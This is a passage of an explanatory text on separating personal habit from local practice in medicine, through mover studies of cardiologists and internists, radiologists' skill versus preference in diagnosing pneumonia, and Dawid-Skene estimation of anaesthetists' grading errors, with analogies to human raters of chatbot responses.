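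Other things may change at the same time as the move. The test may be spreading everywhere, or doctors may test more in any new job because they don't yet know the patients. Researchers deal with this by comparing moves in opposite directions. Suppose that doctors who move to the high-use region raise their rates by 15 points on average, while those who move the other way cut theirs by 9. If c is the change common to all movers, then:

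place difference + c = 15

−place difference + c = −9

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives a place difference of 12 points, and c is 3.

### Patients who move

Wennberg's critics could object that patients in high-use regions were sicker in ways the records missed. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, tested this objection by following patients who moved. Medicare spent an average of $14,423 per patient in Miami in 2010 and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. If Miami's doctors and hospitals cause the difference, a patient who moves to Minneapolis should soon use about as little care as her new neighbours, but if people in Miami are simply sicker, her use should not change.

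The researchers used a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2008. In the year patients moved, their use of care changed by about half of the gap between the two regions, and it changed little afterward. They attributed 47% of the difference between high-use and low-use regions to the patients and the rest to the places. The patients' share was large for preventive care and emergency visits, where patients have considerable choice, and smaller for diagnostic tests, scans and hospital stays.

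Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Patients' illnesses and preferences explain nearly half of the variation, far more than most earlier researchers had found by adjusting for recorded characteristics. Recorded illness is a poor basis for adjustment because doctors who test more also diagnose more. After correcting for this, Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that measured health might explain about a quarter of the total variation. The rest of the patients' share could be preference or unmeasured illness.

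A patient who moves changes doctors and hospitals at the same time, so these results can't show how much of the share attributed to place is due to doctors. Measuring that requires studying doctors who move.

### Cardiologists who move

Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed 19,945 American cardiologists who treated heart attack patients on Medicare between 1998 and 2012. Of these cardiologists, 3,089 moved between the 306 regions that Wennberg had used. Molitor recorded whether each patient had cardiac catheterization within two days of entering hospital. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage. About 48% of patients had it, but regional rates ranged from 24% to 73%.

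Heart attacks suit this design because they are emergencies. Patients seldom travel far for treatment, and a hospital typically gives a new patient to whichever cardiologist is on call, which limits differences in case mix. Molitor linked each patient to the first cardiologist who treated them. He also left each doctor's patients out of the regional rates used to explain that doctor's behaviour, so that the doctor's own choices could not affect those rates.

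Cardiologists who moved to high-use regions had previously practised much like colleagues who left the same region for low-use ones. In the first year after the move, a doctor's catheterization rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 points for each point of difference between the old and new surroundings. The lower figures come from comparing regions and the higher ones from comparing hospitals. Molitor followed the doctors for up to eight years, and their rates stayed roughly level after the first year.

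The doctors still kept some of their old habits. Among cardiologists in the same hospital, those who came from a region with a catheterization rate 10 percentage points higher catheterized about 1.7 percentage points more of their patients. Molitor calculated from this comparison that doctors' surroundings could explain at most 83% of the regional differences.

Molitor found that doctors who moved changed quickly, with no gradual drift towards local practice over several years, and that experienced doctors changed about as much as recent graduates. This is evidence against a well-known theory that doctors form their style in training and then slowly learn from colleagues. Under that theory, the change would have been gradual, and smaller for doctors late in their careers.

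Missing equipment was not the main reason either. About 89% of the patients entered hospitals with a catheterization laboratory, and the results hardly changed when Molitor looked only at those hospitals. He suggests that emergency staff, nurses and laboratory technicians may affect what a cardiologist can safely do. The movers may also have adopted a local custom, or a local rule that colleagues would have enforced. The hospital claims don't record whether anyone criticized a new arrival, so these possibilities look the same in the data.

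Some evidence suggests that local practice matters less when medical guidance is clear. Guidelines generally favour early catheterization when an artery is completely blocked, but call for more judgment when the blockage is partial. Molitor found that doctors who moved adapted less to the practice of their new region when treating complete blockages. The difference was small and statistically insignificant when he compared hospitals instead of regions, so the result only modestly supports Wennberg's view that local custom has more influence when doctors are uncertain.

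Doyle and Staiger (2025), in *Physician Group Influences on Treatment Intensity and Health*, narrowed "place" to the medical group by studying internists, who specialize in general adult medicine, when they changed groups but stayed in the same hospital. Joining a group that treated patients 10% more intensively immediately raised a doctor's own intensity by about 2.7%, and joining a less intensive group lowered it. The hospital's beds and machines stayed the same, so they can't explain the shift. The group's customs could explain it, but so could its pay or billing methods. Doyle and Staiger detected no change in patients' health.

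### Patients, doctors and places in one model

Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, combined moves by patients with moves by doctors. They used a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2013, with about 650,000 patients and 75,000 doctors who moved. An "encounter" in their study means all the care that one patient receives from one doctor in a year. Leaving out the adjustments for age, year and time since a move, their main equation is:

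log of care in an encounter = patient effect + doctor effect + place effect + remainder

Patients who see several doctors in one region help separate the effects of doctors from those of patients, and moves between regions separate both from the effects of the place. A second equation uses the patient and the place to predict how many doctors the patient sees in a year. The place effects, which the researchers call the practice environment, include the effects of hospital capacity, ownership, competition and organizational culture.

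When doctors moved, the care they gave per patient closed only about 40% of the gap between their old and new regions. The other 60% is not a direct measure of the doctors' share of regional differences, because residents' total care also depends on how many doctors they see. Wherever they work, some doctors may also attract patients who want more care. The full model accounts for both and divides the difference between regions with above-median and below-median use as follows.

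| Source of the difference | All care | Primary care | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice within a specialty | 20% | 19% | 3% |
| Mix of specialties | 15% | – | – |
| Patients | 46% | 51% | 13% |
| Practice environment | 13% | 26% | 82% |
| Matching of patients to doctors | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Doctors therefore explain 35% of the variation in all care, and the practice environment explains 13%. The environment's share is small because two larger effects partly offset each other. Differences in the number of doctors patients see add 32% to the gap, but the environment's effect on care per encounter reduces it by about 20%, because regions with doctors who favor intensive care tend to have environments that limit the care in each encounter.

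The split between doctors and environment also depends on how referrals are counted. A doctor who often refers patients to colleagues increases the number of doctors those patients see, and Badinski and colleagues count this as part of the environment. If all of the environment's effect on the number of encounters came from doctors, the doctors' share would be 68%, which is why the researchers describe that share as at least a third.

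Even the part that belongs to doctors includes something that doctors in the same region have in common, such as their training. If their habits were unrelated to where they worked, those habits would largely average out within each region, leaving little difference between regional averages. Still, the doctor effects vary far more between individuals than between regions. Within a specialty, a doctor one standard deviation above average gives about twice as much care per encounter as the average doctor, while a region one standard deviation above average gives about 11% more. Some of the individual spread is presumably chance, since many doctors had few encounters in the data, and some may reflect skill.

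A habit that a doctor brings to a new region may itself be the local custom of an old one. Badinski and colleagues note that American doctors tend to practise where they trained. If a hospital teaches its trainees a habit and most of them stay nearby, the model will attribute that habit to the doctors, even though it came from local training. By the same reasoning, Molitor's movers brought some of their former region's practice with them.

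### Why cardiology differs

Molitor found that the practice environment matters at least twice as much as the doctor, whereas Badinski and colleagues found that doctors matter almost three times as much as the environment. Most of this disagreement disappears in the cardiology column of the table, where the environment explains 82% of the difference and doctors explain 3%. Cardiologists who moved also adjusted faster and further than primary care doctors.

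Badinski and colleagues suggest that cardiologists depend more on equipment, such as catheterization laboratories, than a primary care doctor deciding whether to order a blood test. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Molitor's results barely changed in hospitals that had a catheterization laboratory. Staffing and teamwork may matter more than having the laboratory.

The studies also measured different things. Molitor looked at one decision about a patient who had already reached a cardiologist, while Badinski and colleagues measured all the cardiology care that a region's residents received in a year. Badinski and colleagues found that 78 of the environment's 82 percentage points came from the number of cardiologists that patients saw. A region can increase that number without changing how any cardiologist treats a heart attack. Both studies find that the environment dominates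 in cardiology, but different features of it may be responsible in each.

### What the estimates assume

Mover designs compare each doctor with her earlier self, so they don't require doctors to move at random. A doctor who has always preferred invasive treatment can choose a high-use region without distorting the result. The result is misleading if her preference shifts toward her destination's practice just as she moves. In a 2012 survey that Badinski and colleagues cite, dissatisfaction with their current practice was among doctors' most common reasons for moving. If a cardiologist becomes convinced that his hospital treats patients too cautiously and leaves for a less cautious one, the estimated effect of the new hospital will include a change of mind that happened before he arrived.

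If doctors' views had been changing gradually before they moved, they would already have started to practise more like their future colleagues. Neither study found such a trend. A sudden change of mind in the month of the move would not show up in earlier behaviour, but such changes would have to be common and bring doctors closer to practice at their destination to explain much of the results.

The usual model also assumes that effects are additive, meaning that a given place changes every doctor's behaviour by the same amount, or by the same percentage if the behaviour is measured in logarithms. Molitor's hospital results don't fit this assumption perfectly. For each point of difference between the old and new hospitals' rates, doctors who moved to more intensive hospitals changed their own rates by about 0.27 points more than doctors who moved to less intensive ones.

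Such an asymmetry can look like a general trend. In the invented example, rates rose by 15 points for doctors who moved to the high-use region and fell by 9 for those who moved the other way, which the calculation explained as a place difference of 12 and a common rise of 3. The same numbers would appear if there were no common rise and doctors responded more strongly to a move to a high-use region than to a move away from one. Molitor could distinguish the two because his doctors faced gaps of many sizes, and an unequal response grows with the gap while a common rise is the same for every mover.

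Finally, the analyst can compare two regions only if moving doctors link them, either directly or through other regions. If some doctors move between regions A and B, and others between B and C, the analyst can compare A with C even if nobody moves between them directly. In the data of Badinski and colleagues, the largest connected network contained over 99% of encounters. Molitor had only 3,089 movers for more than 46,000 possible pairs of regions, so he estimated one average response to a change of surroundings instead of measuring each pair.

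The doctors whose moves provide the links may not be typical. Half of Molitor's movers changed region within eight years of finishing their cardiology training, while the median for other cardiologists in the data was 14 years. But movers and non-movers had similar catheterization rates overall, and doctors who moved far adapted about as much as those who moved shorter distances. Still, nobody can observe how the doctors who stayed would have responded to a move.

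### Practices found everywhere

Successfully separating person from place doesn't show which place's practice is right. *Re-Examining Geographic Variation in Health and Health Care* (Finkelstein and Gentzkow, 2026) used movers to estimate each region's effect on spending and on life expectancy at 65. Regions that raised spending more did not raise life expectancy more. The extra care may have had little value, or some regions may have been less efficient, spending more and achieving less. If inefficiency is the reason, cutting Miami's spending to Minneapolis's level could still harm patients there.

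A mover design can't explain a practice that is the same everywhere, which is a more basic limit for an observer looking for shared norms. Suppose cardiologists in every region give a certain drug to 95% of eligible patients. A doctor who moves will prescribe it at the same rate before and after, so there is no regional gap to divide between personal habit and local practice. The design can't show whether the doctors regard leaving the drug out as a serious fault or all picked up the same habit in medical school.

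The mathematics has the same limit, because adding 10 points to every doctor's effect and subtracting 10 from every place's effect leaves all the predicted rates unchanged. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the national averages of the patient, place and year effects. They don't need to, because they are explaining differences between regions, but a norm that the whole profession follows would be part of those averages.

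A change that happens everywhere also drops out of the estimated effect of moving. The average regional rate of early catheterization rose from 34% in 1998 to 58% in 2012, a bigger change than most doctors experienced when they moved. Molitor's model attributes this rise to the calendar years, which is right for measuring that effect. The model doesn't address whether cardiologists had adopted a new standard or were following a fashion.

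### Raters who change project

Mover designs could in principle also separate the habits of people who rate chatbot responses from the practice of the projects they work on. This is an analogy with medicine, and raters may not behave like doctors. Suppose raters on one project reject 20% of responses and raters on another reject 35%. If raters who move to the stricter project go from rejecting 20% to rejecting 29%, their rate has risen by 9 of the 15 points that separate the projects, which suggests that 60% of the difference comes from the project.

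The developer would need to give each rater a permanent identifier. If a contractor issues new account numbers for every project, a rater who moves between projects looks like two different people. The developer would also need to have raters on both projects rate some of the same responses, or random samples from one pool, as when comparing raters' totals.

If two groups of raters judge the same responses and one group rejects more, either its raters or its instructions could be stricter. To tell which, some raters have to change projects, preferably in both directions. Developers have an advantage over medical researchers because they can choose at random who moves. If they promote only raters who already agree with the new project's standards, or who have recently become stricter, they risk the same bias as with the cardiologist who changed his mind before leaving.

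A change of guidelines within a project can be more informative than a change of project, which may also bring new pay, new software and new supervisors. The developer should introduce the new guidelines to randomly chosen groups on different dates. If everyone received them on the same day, their effect could not be distinguished from that of any other change that week. The developer should also compare judgments made at similar points in each working session, in case raters' judgments drift as they work.

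A single mover would provide little information. If a rater judges 100 responses before the move and 100 after, and rejects about a quarter, chance alone gives the change in the rejection rate a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is large next to an expected change of 9 points. Averaging over 50 movers reduces that standard deviation to below 1 point, though real differences in how people adapt would add further variation.

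If raters on every project prefer answers that sound confident, moving raters between projects won't show why. When all the projects have an instruction to reward confidence, the developer could remove it for a random group of raters. If their preference weakened, the instruction was at least partly responsible. If it didn't, the developer would still need Hart's test to tell whether the raters treat confidence as a standard or are just used to it.

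## Radiologists reading for pneumonia and the split between skill and preference

A mover design can show that a difference in treatment comes from the doctor and not the place, but it can't show whether the difference is one of skill or preference. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 12% of her patients and a colleague in 9% of his, although their patients are equally ill. She may worry more about sending a sick patient home, or she may be less skilled at reading the images, so that more of them look suspicious to her. Her diagnosis rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

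Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from preference by also looking at which patients came back with pneumonia that the first reading had missed. According to *Missed diagnoses*, an article from Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR), Chan and Gentzkow had planned to study how radiologists communicate with other doctors. They checked the accuracy of the readings only as a first step, but what they found became the subject of the study.

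### A signal and a threshold

In Chan and colleagues' model, a radiologist makes a diagnosis in two steps. She first forms an impression of how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. This impression is a noisy signal, and her skill is the correlation between the signal and the patient's actual condition. The correlation would be 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one who saw nothing useful. She then sets a threshold and diagnoses pneumonia in every patient whose signal exceeds it.

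Her threshold depends on how she weighs the two possible errors. Suppose she thinks that a miss is β times as bad as a false alarm, and that a patient has probability p of pneumonia. The expected cost of sending the patient home is βp, and the expected cost of diagnosing is 1 − p. She should therefore diagnose whenever

p > 1/(1 + β)

If β is 6.7, she should diagnose any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 13%. In this model, β is her preference.

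The table below shows the model's predictions for four radiologists who each see 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia. Their skill and β values are within the range Chan and colleagues estimated for real radiologists.

| Radiologist | Skill | β | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried about misses | 0.85 | 5.6 | 99 | 12 | 60 |
| More worried about misses | 0.85 | 7.9 | 121 | 9 | 79 |
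| Sharper reader | 0.93 | 6.7 | 95 | 5 | 49 |
| Weaker reader | 0.76 | 6.7 | 118 | 15 | 82 |

The first two radiologists see equally well. The more worried one diagnoses 22 more patients, catches about three more cases and raises about 19 more false alarms. The last two have the same preference, yet the weaker reader diagnoses 23 more patients and still misses 10 more cases. She diagnoses more because her blurred impressions leave more patients with a chance of pneumonia above 13%. (This does not hold at every level of skill. A reader who saw nothing useful would give every patient the same 5% chance and diagnose nobody.)

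Researchers usually draw such differences as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis is the share of sick patients whom the radiologist diagnoses, and the horizontal axis is the share of healthy patients whom she diagnoses by mistake. A radiologist who diagnosed nobody would be at the bottom left, and one who diagnosed everybody at the top right. Changing her threshold moves her along a curve between these corners, and a more skilled radiologist has a higher curve.

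In the table, the less worried radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 77% of sick patients and 6% of healthy ones, and the more worried one in 83% and 8%. Both points lie on one curve. The sharper reader diagnoses it in 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, and the weaker reader in 70% and 9%. No upward-sloping curve passes through both of these points, so the two readers must differ in skill.

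### Emergency X-rays at veterans' hospitals

The comparison works only if the radiologists see similar patients. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that a radiologist with sicker patients could both diagnose more cases and miss more without being any less skilled. In the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which treats American military veterans, whoever is on call usually reads the next X-ray. Chan and colleagues therefore treated the assignment of X-rays to radiologists as random after adjusting for hospital, hour, day of the week and month.

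The sample began as about 5.5 million chest X-rays ordered at 104 VHA sites between October 1999 and September 2015. The final sample of 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists excludes patients who had had another emergency chest X-ray in the previous 30 days, radiologists with fewer than 100 cases, and some incomplete records.

A patient counted as diagnosed if the records showed pneumonia within 12 hours of the X-ray order. A miss was a patient who had no such diagnosis but was diagnosed with pneumonia within 10 days of the X-ray. False alarms leave no similar evidence, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient ever had pneumonia. But with random assignment, every radiologist should see the same proportion of sick patients, so anyone who knows that proportion can work out a radiologist's false alarms from her diagnoses and misses.

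Chan and colleagues made two corrections. They estimated that doctors had ordered about a third of the X-rays for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, such as a suspected broken rib. They also estimated that 2.6% of the remaining undiagnosed patients without visible pneumonia would develop it soon after, which no radiologist could have seen. After these corrections, the radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed 8.9% of patients, and the one at the 90th percentile 12.3%. Miss rates, measured as a share of all patients, ranged from 0.2% to 1.8% between the same percentiles. Some of this spread is chance, since misses are rare and the average radiologist had only about 1,460 cases.

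### More diagnoses and more misses

If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. When a radiologist lowers her threshold, each extra patient she diagnoses either has pneumonia, which removes one miss, or doesn't, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. So 100 extra diagnoses should reduce misses by between 0 and 100. This is true for any preferences and any shape of the ROC curve.

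Chan and colleagues instead found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases, with about 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses (standard error 3). Differences in preference alone, however large, can't produce this result. The radiologists who diagnosed more must also have been less accurate, by enough to cause more misses than their lower thresholds prevented.

The main threat to this conclusion is case mix. The researchers had 77 measures of the patients and the X-ray orders, including age, earlier illnesses, temperature and blood pressure. These measures strongly predicted which patients would be diagnosed, but only weakly predicted how often their radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. On these measures alone, radiologists who diagnosed more had slightly sicker patients, enough to produce about 10 extra misses per 100 extra diagnoses. The figure of 29 already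 adjusts for this. At 44 sites where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, the number of extra misses expected from these measures fell from 10 to about 2, while the adjusted result rose from 29 to 34. Chan and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of adjustments, and none brought the result close to zero.

Another possible problem is that some patients with missed pneumonia never return to a VHA hospital, or return to a doctor who misses it again. The results were similar when the researchers included only patients who relied heavily on the VHA, and when they counted only misses serious enough to need a hospital stay.

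The same reasoning can rank some pairs of radiologists. If one diagnoses 12% and misses 1.5% while another diagnoses 10% and misses 1%, the first is less skilled, unless each is better at a different part of the job. If the first missed only 0.5%, either could be more skilled, because a lower threshold for diagnosis might explain her fewer misses.

### Estimates of skill and preference

The direction of the result shows that skill varies, but measuring how much it varies requires stronger assumptions. Chan and colleagues assumed that signals follow a normal distribution, that radiologists know their own skill, and that skill and preference are unrelated across radiologists. They estimated that skill averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9.

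In a simulation where all radiologists had average skill but kept their different preferences, diagnosis rates varied 39% less and miss rates varied 78% less. Giving everyone the same preference instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. The table of four radiologists shows why. The gaps in preference and skill change the number of diagnoses by similar amounts, but the skill gap changes the number of misses about three times as much as the preference gap does.

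Skill and preference both cover more here than in everyday use. Skill includes effort, help from colleagues and how clearly the radiologist explains her findings to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. The more skilled radiologists tended to be older, and they spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones. Preference includes anything else that moves the threshold, such as financial incentives or a radiologist's mistaken view of her own skill. An overconfident radiologist who sets her threshold too high would look like someone who doesn't mind missing cases.

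The radiologists also shared a strong preference for avoiding misses. Even at the 10th percentile, they treated a miss as more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The estimate can't show whether this reflects a shared norm, a habit from training or a common fear of lawsuits. It is also imprecise, with an average of 6.7 and a standard error of 1.7.

### The case against a uniform rate

When diagnosis rates vary widely, a guideline that brings all radiologists to the same rate would help if they differed only in preference, because at least some of them would be weighing the errors differently from how society would want. If they differ in skill, a uniform rate can make things worse.

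Suppose a hospital requires the sharper and weaker readers from the table to diagnose pneumonia in 106 patients each. The sharper reader catches about 1.3 more cases but raises 10 more false alarms. Since a miss counts as much as 6.7 false alarms, the extra cases are worth fewer than 9 false alarms, and the change is a net loss. The weaker reader avoids 10 false alarms but misses about 1.6 more cases, which is also a net loss. Both do worse because each had already chosen the best threshold for their level of skill.

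Such losses are small. In the 2021 revision of Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's 2019 working paper, the best single threshold for all radiologists raised misses from 0.194 to 0.200 per true case of pneumonia and reduced false alarms from 1.268 to 1.232. On a scale where 0 is current practice and 1 is perfect diagnosis, the overall change was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015. The study therefore doesn't establish that a uniform rate would do harm, but it gives little reason to expect much benefit from one.

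Reading X-rays more accurately would do far more. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill scored 0.059 on the same scale, and having two radiologists combine their impressions of each X-ray scored 0.348. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes the two make unrelated errors, and colleagues at one hospital may well make the same ones.

These calculations assume that the average radiologist's preference is the right one. The data can't test this assumption because they can show only how radiologists weigh errors. If society cared much less about missed cases than radiologists do, for instance because overusing antibiotics causes more harm than they think, a common threshold could bring large gains.

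Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia at the same rate can also differ in skill. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate at the 90th percentile was 0.7 percentage points higher than at the 10th. A comparison of rates like Wennberg's would show no variation among these radiologists, even though some send home many more sick patients. A trainee who copied the group's average threshold could also go wrong, because weaker readers use a low threshold to compensate for what they can't see, and that threshold would be a mistake for a more skilled reader.

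### Studies that held one of the two fixed

Earlier researchers usually had to assume that doctors differed only in skill or only in preference. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, in 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. They let doctors differ in their threshold for ordering a scan, but assumed that all doctors ranked patients in the same order. The doctors who ordered the most scans had the smallest share of positive results. The researchers attributed this to low thresholds, but being poor at choosing patients would also lower that share. They could not check how many cases each doctor missed, because they knew the results only for patients who had a scan.

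Abaluck and colleagues found errors that the doctors shared. Doctors gave too little weight to known risk factors in patients' medical histories, and they tested Black patients less often than others despite their higher risk. Under the researchers' preferred assumptions, correcting the weights on patients' other conditions would have raised the net benefit of testing by more than 300%, while ending excessive testing would have raised it by 60%. The researchers could detect these shared errors because the scan results gave them a standard that did not depend on the doctors' agreement.

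Currie and MacLeod (2014), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, studied caesarean sections in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006, allowing doctors to differ in skill. They used what New Jersey doctors usually did to estimate how suitable each mother was for the operation. They then measured how strongly each doctor's decisions followed that estimate, and treated a strong response as a sign of diagnostic skill. Chan and colleagues say this approach assumes that doctors have the same preferences. Currie and MacLeod did let doctors' overall caesarean rates differ, but attributed the differences to surgical skill, prices and beliefs about patients.

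Measuring skill against usual practice may underrate a doctor who departs from a bad custom. Currie and MacLeod therefore checked their measure against the health of mothers and babies. An improvement of one standard deviation in diagnostic skill was associated with 15.5% fewer caesareans among lower-risk mothers and 5.5% more among higher-risk ones, and with fewer bad outcomes in both groups. They concluded that cutting every doctor's caesarean rate would deny the operation to some women who need it.

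Researchers who study judges often assume equal skill too. They compare defendants assigned by chance to strict or lenient judges, and use the difference to estimate the effect of prison. The usual method assumes that all judges rank defendants in the same order, so a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others. Applied to the VHA data, this method would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. Yet the data had passed the usual checks of the assumption, which test whether radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often overall also do so within groups such as older or younger patients.

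*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) proposes a weaker assumption, under which only judges with the same observed characteristics need to rank cases alike. *Leniency Designs* (2025) points out that rankings can also differ because decision-makers use several criteria and weigh them differently, so lack of skill is only one possible explanation.

### Ratings with no later outcome

Chan and colleagues name three conditions for using their method elsewhere. Cases must reach decision-makers roughly at random. The decision-makers must be trying to match their decisions to some fact about each case. And researchers must be able to observe evidence of that fact after at least one of the possible decisions. A developer who collects ratings of AI responses can easily meet the first condition but often not the other two, since, for example, no later event shows whether an answer was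 too blunt.

For factual errors, the developer can supply the missing outcome by planting errors in the responses. Suppose two raters each judge whether an error is present in each of 1,000 responses, 100 of which contain one. One rater flags 200 responses and misses 20 errors, while the other flags 250 and misses 40. As with the radiologists, the second rater is less accurate, provided the samples are large enough to rule out chance.

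This conclusion would not follow if the developer had asked whether each response was acceptable overall. The second rater might spot every error but accept responses with small ones, and reject many others for being rude. She would then reject more responses and accept more with errors because of her preferences. Two raters who rank chatbot responses differently may both be right by their own standards. The pneumonia model avoids this ambiguity because each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so any difference in how radiologists rank patients is due to error.

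Planted errors would also let a developer vary a rater's threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the payoffs moves people's thresholds without changing what they can perceive. In some sessions, a developer could pay more for each error caught, and in others, more for avoiding false alarms. If the rater's accuracy stayed the same, the results would give several points on her ROC curve, whereas Chan and colleagues had only one point for each radiologist.

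Many of the judgments that developers collect have no such answer key. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) attributes differences between raters to ambiguous items and to raters' beliefs, values, expertise and personality, and notes that some rating tasks have no universally accepted standard. Raters' agreement with one another is not a substitute measure of accuracy, since using it that way may discard valid minority views, as *NUTMEG* (2025) warns. A developer can measure how often raters disagree about tone or tact, but can't place them on an ROC curve without an independent standard.

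## Anaesthetists grading patients and the estimate of a shared answer

The pneumonia researchers could count radiologists' misses because some patients came back ill. Many judgments have no later outcome to check them against, so the only evidence of whether a judge was right is what other judges said about the same case. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and each judge's error rates together from the judges' answers alone.

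Their data came from five anaesthetists, who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), who reanalysed the grades in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, explain that the anaesthetists worked from a standard form for each patient. One anaesthetist (A below) graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven grades.

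Only 16 of the 45 patients received the same grade all seven times. Anaesthetist A graded 13 patients differently on different occasions, always by a single point. The forms had not changed, so this was occasion noise. Some of the disagreement between anaesthetists was more regular. For example, anaesthetist B gave a 3 to seven of the 14 patients whom A graded 2 every time.

### A true class and an error table

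In the model, each patient belongs to one true class, which nobody observes, and each anaesthetist has an error table. Each row lists the probability of every grade the anaesthetist might give a patient in one true class. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, they estimated that anaesthetist A gave class 1 patients a grade of 1 with probability 0.86, a 2 with probability 0.10, and a 3 or a 4 with probability 0.02 each. Unlike a single accuracy score, the table shows whether an anaesthetist tends to grade too high or too low.

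Anyone who knew the tables could work out a patient's class with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose there are only two classes, fit and unfit, and a patient is equally likely to be either. A judge who is right 90% of the time says "fit", and two judges who are right 60% of the time say "unfit". The better judge is nine times as likely to say "fit" about a fit patient as about an unfit one. Each of the others is only 4/6 times as likely to say "unfit" about a fit patient as about an unfit one. The odds that the patient is fit are therefore:

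0.9/0.1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 = 9 × (4/6)² = 4 to 1

That is a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would have given the opposite answer. Six of the weaker judges would have to say "unfit" to outweigh the better one.

In practice nobody knows the tables, and estimating them seems to require knowing the true classes. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets round this by starting from a guess and alternating between the two:

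1. Guess each patient's class from the raw grades. A patient with five grades of 3 and two of 4 starts with a 5/7 chance of being in class 3 and a 2/7 chance of being in class 4.
2. In the maximisation step, estimate the error tables as if these chances were fractions of patients. The patient in the example counts as 5/7 of a patient in the class 3 row of each anaesthetist's table, and 2/7 of a patient in the class 4 row. The same fractions, averaged over all patients, give the share of patients in each class.
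3. In the expectation step, put the new tables and shares into Bayes' rule to recalculate every patient's chances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round makes the observed grades less probable under the model, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". It can still stop at estimates that are better than any nearby ones but not the best overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that this makes the method's performance hard to guarantee, and they use a different method for the first stage.

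Three judges are enough to identify the model when there are two classes. Each judge has two unknown error rates, and the share of fit patients is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns. Three judges can give eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data give seven independent numbers. With two judges, there are five unknowns and only three independent numbers. Even with many judges, the model matches the data equally well if "fit" and "unfit" are swapped and every judge is usually wrong, so the analyst has to assume that judges are right more often than not.

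Small samples cause a further problem. One patient received five grades of 3 and two of 4, yet Dawid and Skene's estimates put this patient in class 4. The two anaesthetists who gave the 4s had never given a 4 to a patient estimated to be in class 3, so their estimated probability of doing so was zero. A single zero rules out a class, whatever grades the other anaesthetists gave. The estimates put only eight patients in classes 3 and 4 combined, far too few to conclude that an error never happens.

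Pullin and colleagues avoided such zeros by adding a weak prior assumption, roughly equivalent to having already seen each anaesthetist grade eight patients from each class and get 60% right. Their version gives the same patient a 98% chance of being in class 3 and leaves serious doubt about only a handful of the 45 patients.

### When most judges share a habit

The method assumes that each case has one true answer and that judges' errors are independent once that answer is fixed. A's repeated grades cast doubt on the second assumption. A gave one patient a 2 on all three occasions, while the other four anaesthetists gave 3, 3, 4 and 3. Pullin and colleagues' refit favours class 2, though this is one of its least certain results. If one such grade from A favours class 2 by 5 to 1, the model counts three of them as 125 to 1. But a doctor who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same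 way again, so the second and third grades add much less evidence than the model assumes.

A habit shared by several judges does more damage. Suppose five anaesthetists assess 100 patients, of whom 60 are fit and 40 unfit. Twenty of the fit patients are over 80. Four of the anaesthetists trained together and call everyone over 80 unfit, while the fifth assesses older patients on their merits. Apart from this habit, nobody makes any mistakes. The answers look like this:

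| Patients | Number | The four say | The fifth says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, 80 or under | 40 | Fit | Fit |
| Fit, over 80 | 20 | Unfit | Fit |
| Unfit | 40 | Unfit | Unfit |

The best-fitting estimates put 60 patients in the unfit class. In the estimated error tables, the four anaesthetists make no mistakes and the fifth wrongly passes a third of unfit patients, although she is the only one who is always right. The true explanation fits the data much worse because four anaesthetists whose errors were independent would be extremely unlikely to make the same 20 mistakes. Recruiting more anaesthetists from the same training programme would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

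Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to five dentists' readings of X-rays of more than 3,600 teeth. For 789 of the teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. In the fitted model, the other four are highly accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better at recognising decay than at recognising healthy teeth. This is reasonable if most of the 789 teeth were sound. But if the fifth dentist noticed early decay that the others missed or did not think worth reporting, many of the supposed false alarms were correct. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the teeth.

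### Testing for a single answer key

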